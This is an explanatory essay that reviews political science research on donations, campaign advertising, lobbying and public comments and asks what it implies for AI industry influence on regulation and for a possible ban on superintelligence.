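Britain's AI bill was delayed while ministers were meeting AI companies regularly, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the meetings. Every account of AI lobbying has this problem. Political scientists have tried to get round it with randomised experiments and with large samples of issues that include the lobbying campaigns nobody wrote about.

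Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and it finds that money influences policy less than campaigners say. The Campaign Legal Center, for example, says corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". It points to the millions that AI companies and other interests gave Donald Trump after he won the 2024 election, and says the AI industry's gifts brought clear "returns" in influence. But Trump had promised before the election to repeal Joe Biden's order on AI, so he might have followed much the same policy without the gifts.

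### Donors and meetings in Congress

Donations can seem more influential than they are, because donors mostly support politicians who already agree with them and might have listened anyway. But if a group gives mainly to undecided politicians, its donations will seem ineffective even when they work. Kalla and Broockman report in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that a 2003 survey of the research found more than 75% of it was inconclusive or pointed against donations having influence.

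Their own study avoided the problem by using random assignment. In the summer of 2013 they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. CREDO emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party and none yet sponsors of the bill, asking each office for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen of the group's local members.

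All of these local members had given money to political campaigns, but CREDO mentioned this to only a randomly chosen third of the offices. Its requests to those offices said that "active political donors" wanted a meeting, while its otherwise identical requests to the rest said "concerned constituents."

| Meeting the office offered | Told they were donors (64 offices) | Told they were constituents (127 offices) |
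|---|---|---|
| With the member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| With any senior staff member or above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| With anyone | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The donors did not get more meetings, but they met with more senior people. A difference as large as the one in the first row would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The size of the difference is much less certain, because the percentages represent only eight offices in one group and three in the other.

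Nothing in the emails indicated that the donors had given to the legislator in question, so an office may have hoped for a first donation or wanted to keep the money away from an opponent. Unspent money in a super PAC's reserve is supposed to work in much the same way. Kalla and Broockman compare research that counts only the money spent to a police force that judges the role of guns in robberies only by the guns robbers fire.

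The experiment shows almost nothing about policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and the House never voted on it. All the offices belonged to one party, and the emails described the visitors as part of the legislator's "base", so a hostile office might have reacted differently.

These were ordinary donors, and none of them "pointed to huge super PAC gifts", the researchers wrote in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network. They expect big donors to gain access even more easily, which is probably true. But the chief executive of Nvidia or OpenAI could see most senators without giving anything, and Google often met British ministers without funding a super PAC there. A donation probably adds less to the access of a company like that than to that of an unknown group.

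### Campaign advertising and votes

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) studied whether campaigns change how people vote. They combined the results of 40 existing studies, mostly randomised experiments on real campaigns, and added nine of their own. The table gives the averages from the existing studies, in percentage points of the vote among the people campaigns tried to persuade. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

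| Type of election and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The figure in the first row means that a campaign changes about one vote for every 800 voters it contacts shortly before a general election. The nine new experiments, which tested door-to-door canvassing, also had an average effect of zero. Kalla and Broockman think most voters follow their party and, by the last weeks, have already heard whatever a campaign could tell them. In a primary, the candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party.

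But the evidence on primaries is thin. The average comes from seven estimates, ranging from 0.4 points for recorded phone calls to 42 points for visits by the candidate, and the interval around it includes zero. None of the seven tested television or online advertising, which AI super PACs used heavily in 2026. The best later example, from the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, also involved canvassing. A canvass six weeks before the vote raised support for one candidate by 11 points a week later, and most of the effect lasted, according to a press article reposted by Clyburn for Congress.

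Even for general elections, only four of the 29 estimates from the last two months concerned television or online ads. In 2022, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw published a study of television advertising in elections from 2000 to 2018. They found that ads moved votes, and that the effects were much larger in races for lower offices, where voters usually know less about the candidates, than in presidential races. An AI company may therefore get more for its money by spending on state legislative races than on a well-known senator's race.

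Political ads can have a real effect that doesn't show in the election result when both sides advertise, as they did in the New York primary that Alex Bores lost. An experiment measures the effect of one more message from one side while everything else stays the same, so it doesn't account for the money a super PAC's attack can bring in for the candidate it attacked.

One exception for general elections could hurt the AI industry. Kalla and Broockman found signs of persuasion when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and opponents put great effort into identifying the voters who would object to them. For example, a campaign could try this against a candidate who supports data centres.

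The experiments measure voters' reactions and not politicians', and a legislator may fear attack ads that would have persuaded hardly anyone.

### Lobbying resources and results in Washington

News coverage of lobbying favours scandals and big wins. To get a fairer sample, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, selected groups from lobbying disclosure reports, with more active groups more likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each group to name the issue he or she had worked on most recently. The answers produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes.

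The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years. Most issues had two sides, one that wanted change and one that wanted to keep things as they were. The researchers recorded each side's lobbying spending, campaign contributions, members, former officials and allies in government, then checked who got what they wanted.

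According to a published description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, about 60% of the lobbying campaigns studied failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Baumgartner and colleagues found that one of the best single predictors of a campaign's success was whether it was trying to protect existing policy.

Policy can be hard to change even without organised opposition. In 1999 nearly 100 groups, including telecoms companies and consumer organisations, set out to abolish a 3% federal telephone tax that dated from the Spanish-American War. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes how the bill passed the House with two votes against it, then ran out of time in the Senate. By the next session the budget surplus was gone and the bill no longer had a chance of passing.

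Lobbying money may still matter even though resources and results are only weakly linked. Leech and colleagues found that the two sides of an issue usually had similar resources, partly because poorer citizens' groups often worked with rich companies. If both sides can afford good lobbyists, each may need them even if they don't decide who wins. Money could have more effect on the outcome of a dispute in which one side had nearly all of it.

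Allies inside government also mattered. About 40% of the advocates in the study were government officials. Businesses had more than twice as many high-level allies, such as party leaders and White House officials, as citizens' groups did. The companies that wanted to override state AI laws in 2025 also had high-level allies, but they lost to state officials defending existing laws.

The study has limits that matter for AI. Baumgartner and colleagues finished their interviews eight years before super PACs existed, and their method probably missed some disputes in the courts and federal agencies. Because they sampled issues that lobbyists were working on, they also left out issues nobody lobbied for. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, the issues of the poor hardly appear, and money at least guarantees a group a place in the process.

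A group may also have won its main victory years earlier, which a study of attempted policy changes will not count. If existing policy already suits an industry, the industry can win by keeping it in place. Frontier developers started in an even better position, because their technology was so new that there were almost no rules to remove.

### Why business often loses in Brussels

*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) found that companies and their associations did worse than citizens' groups on EU laws. The study used interviews with European Commission officials to help record the positions of 1,043 organisations on 112 disputed issues in 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010.

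This seems to contradict the American finding that defenders of existing policy usually win, since business was mostly defending it. The results differ because the two studies start at different stages. Many of the American issues never came close to a vote. The European study covered only laws the Commission had already proposed, and the Commission avoids proposing laws it expects to fail, so the people seeking change had already got through the hardest stage.

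Business did better when interest groups disagreed little about an issue and when the European Parliament had only a limited role. The AI Act met neither condition, and the companies that opposed binding duties on foundation models failed to prevent them. They had much closer access when outside experts drafted the Code of Practice, on which Parliament had no vote.

Dür and colleagues counted a group as successful if a decision brought policy closer to what the group wanted than it would have been without the decision. Suppose 0 means no rules and 100 means the strictest ones anybody wants. The Commission proposes 80, business lobbies for 0, and the final law comes out at 40. Business has lost by this measure because policy is 40 points further from its goal than it would have been with no law, even though its lobbying may have halved the strictness of the proposed rules.

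Dür and colleagues distinguish success from influence, and note that business may be good at keeping issues off the agenda, which their data can't show. Two earlier studies of EU lobbying had found no difference between types of group. Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen later concluded in *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union* that business is no more influential than other interests. That conclusion is probably safer to rely on than the stronger claim that business does worse.

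### Counting cases of influence on AI rules

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and other researchers at Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin and elsewhere, is the most detailed study so far of influence on AI rules. Seven experts met every week for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From these discussions and earlier research on tobacco, oil and drug companies, they drew up a list of 27 ways companies can capture regulation. The study found 249 cases of influence in 100 news stories.

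They then applied the list to two sets of articles. The first was a random sample of 25 from about 100 articles the experts had collected. The second was 75 Reuters articles published around the EU's AI Act negotiations and three AI summits, which the team narrowed down from 24,629 search results. Two people separately read each article and marked every mechanism they saw.

The most common category was framing the debate, followed by what the researchers call "elusion of law", which mostly meant ignoring existing laws on subjects such as privacy, copyright and competition, or reading them in a very convenient way. About half the articles also contained an argument that could justify weaker rules. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. Appeals to the national interest, including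 the "AI race", were also among the most frequent.

How often a mechanism appeared depended heavily on who had picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The experts had collected stories about capture, while Reuters was covering the news, so the gap in lobbying doesn't reflect a difference in how much companies lobbied.

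The two readers often disagreed as well. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. One reader, for example, counted a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic pressure on the German government, and the other did not. The team discussed each disagreement and dropped the cases it could not settle, which makes the final list more conservative. But another team could easily have reached a different total from the same articles.

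Some of the categories also presuppose capture. For example, a government that "adopts industry framing" counts as a case of it, although ministers may have reached the same view on their own. Articles from the early 2025 period contained about three mechanisms each, up from two before, but this may be because companies became more aggressive or because journalists became more interested in the subject.

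Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show any effect on regulation, though they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Measuring an effect would require comparing what happened to rules that companies fought hard and to similar rules they left alone, and a list of attempts is a useful start.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six US Senate hearings on AI, looking for recurring ideas. This method can trace how an industry argument spreads, but a senator who repeats the argument may already have believed it.

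### Evidence in public comments

US federal agencies often ask for written comments before they act, and anyone can submit one. Some scholars worry that companies use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this concern on 2,664 comments about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. They used language models to identify every source the comments cited.

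In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, public bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone.

A company that can call a minister or a senator has less need to write a well-sourced comment. Companies may also leave that work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did. Citation counts also don't measure a comment's influence. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research which found that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. But they also describe a study of 854 federal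 rules, which found that when agencies mentioned a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

Who responds to a public consultation also depends on how the government asks. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries and finds that very different mixes of people responded. In Australia, 161 individuals and 106 companies took part. By contrast, ministers in London met technology companies far more often than child safety groups, according to the ministers' diaries.

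### What the findings suggest about a ban

None of these studies covers a ban on superintelligence or anything like it. The 98 American issues included a few very large ones, but many were small changes to existing programmes. Applying the results to a ban means assuming that politics works roughly the same way when an industry's whole future is at stake.

Until a ban passes, its opponents have the advantage of defending the status quo. In the United States, they could stop it in committee, by Senate filibuster or by presidential veto, while its supporters would have to win at every stage. American evidence suggests that most attempts to pass a ban would fail even if companies spent very little.

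This prediction could be wrong for three reasons. In the EU, a ban that the Commission had formally proposed would already be past the hardest stage. A government can also act without a new law, as the US Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026. Finally, the same American research found that when policy does change, it tends to change a lot, so years of failed bills would be poor evidence against a ban passing suddenly after a disaster.

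Delay also helps opponents more here than in most disputes. The telephone tax stayed the same while Congress failed to abolish it, but developers can keep working on superintelligence as long as Congress hasn't banned it. If they succeed first, a ban would come too late to prevent it.

Once a ban was in force, the advantage would shift to its supporters, because companies would need a majority to repeal it. The 2026 revision of the EU's AI Act kept the duties on general-purpose models, which were already in force, but postponed the high-risk rules just before most of them were due to start. A law is therefore probably easiest to undo after it passes but before enforcement begins. Companies could also leave the ban in place and push for a narrow definition of superintelligence, or for a regulator with too few staff to check compliance.

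A temporary ban would lose much of this protection. If it ended after five years unless legislators renewed it, the companies would only have to block the renewal, so inaction would again favor them. With a ban that lasted until legislators voted to lift it, the companies would have to win that vote.

Public attention should make private access less useful. Business did better in the EU when there was little conflict, and a proposal to ban superintelligence would cause a great deal. Ministers would find it harder to drop such a proposal quietly than to leave an AI bill out of a King's Speech. But Dür and colleagues measured disagreement between interest groups, not public interest, and a heated public fight could also split voters by party and deadlock Congress. Attention also tends to fade after a law passes. Officials would then have to decide which systems count as superintelligent and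 how to test for them, and would probably need the developers' help.

The finding about money is the riskiest one to apply to AI. Resources predicted little in Washington partly because both sides usually had them. The groups that want stricter AI rules have money now, but if Anthropic, their largest known donor, opposed a ban, nearly all the industry's money could be spent against it. The companies could also spend far more than they did in 2026. Unions, artists and state governments might offset some of that with members and votes.

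The experiments suggest that advertising against a ban would change few votes in a November election but might change more in primaries. Legislators would know this too, and none of this research has measured how many of them would back away from a ban before anyone had bought an ad.
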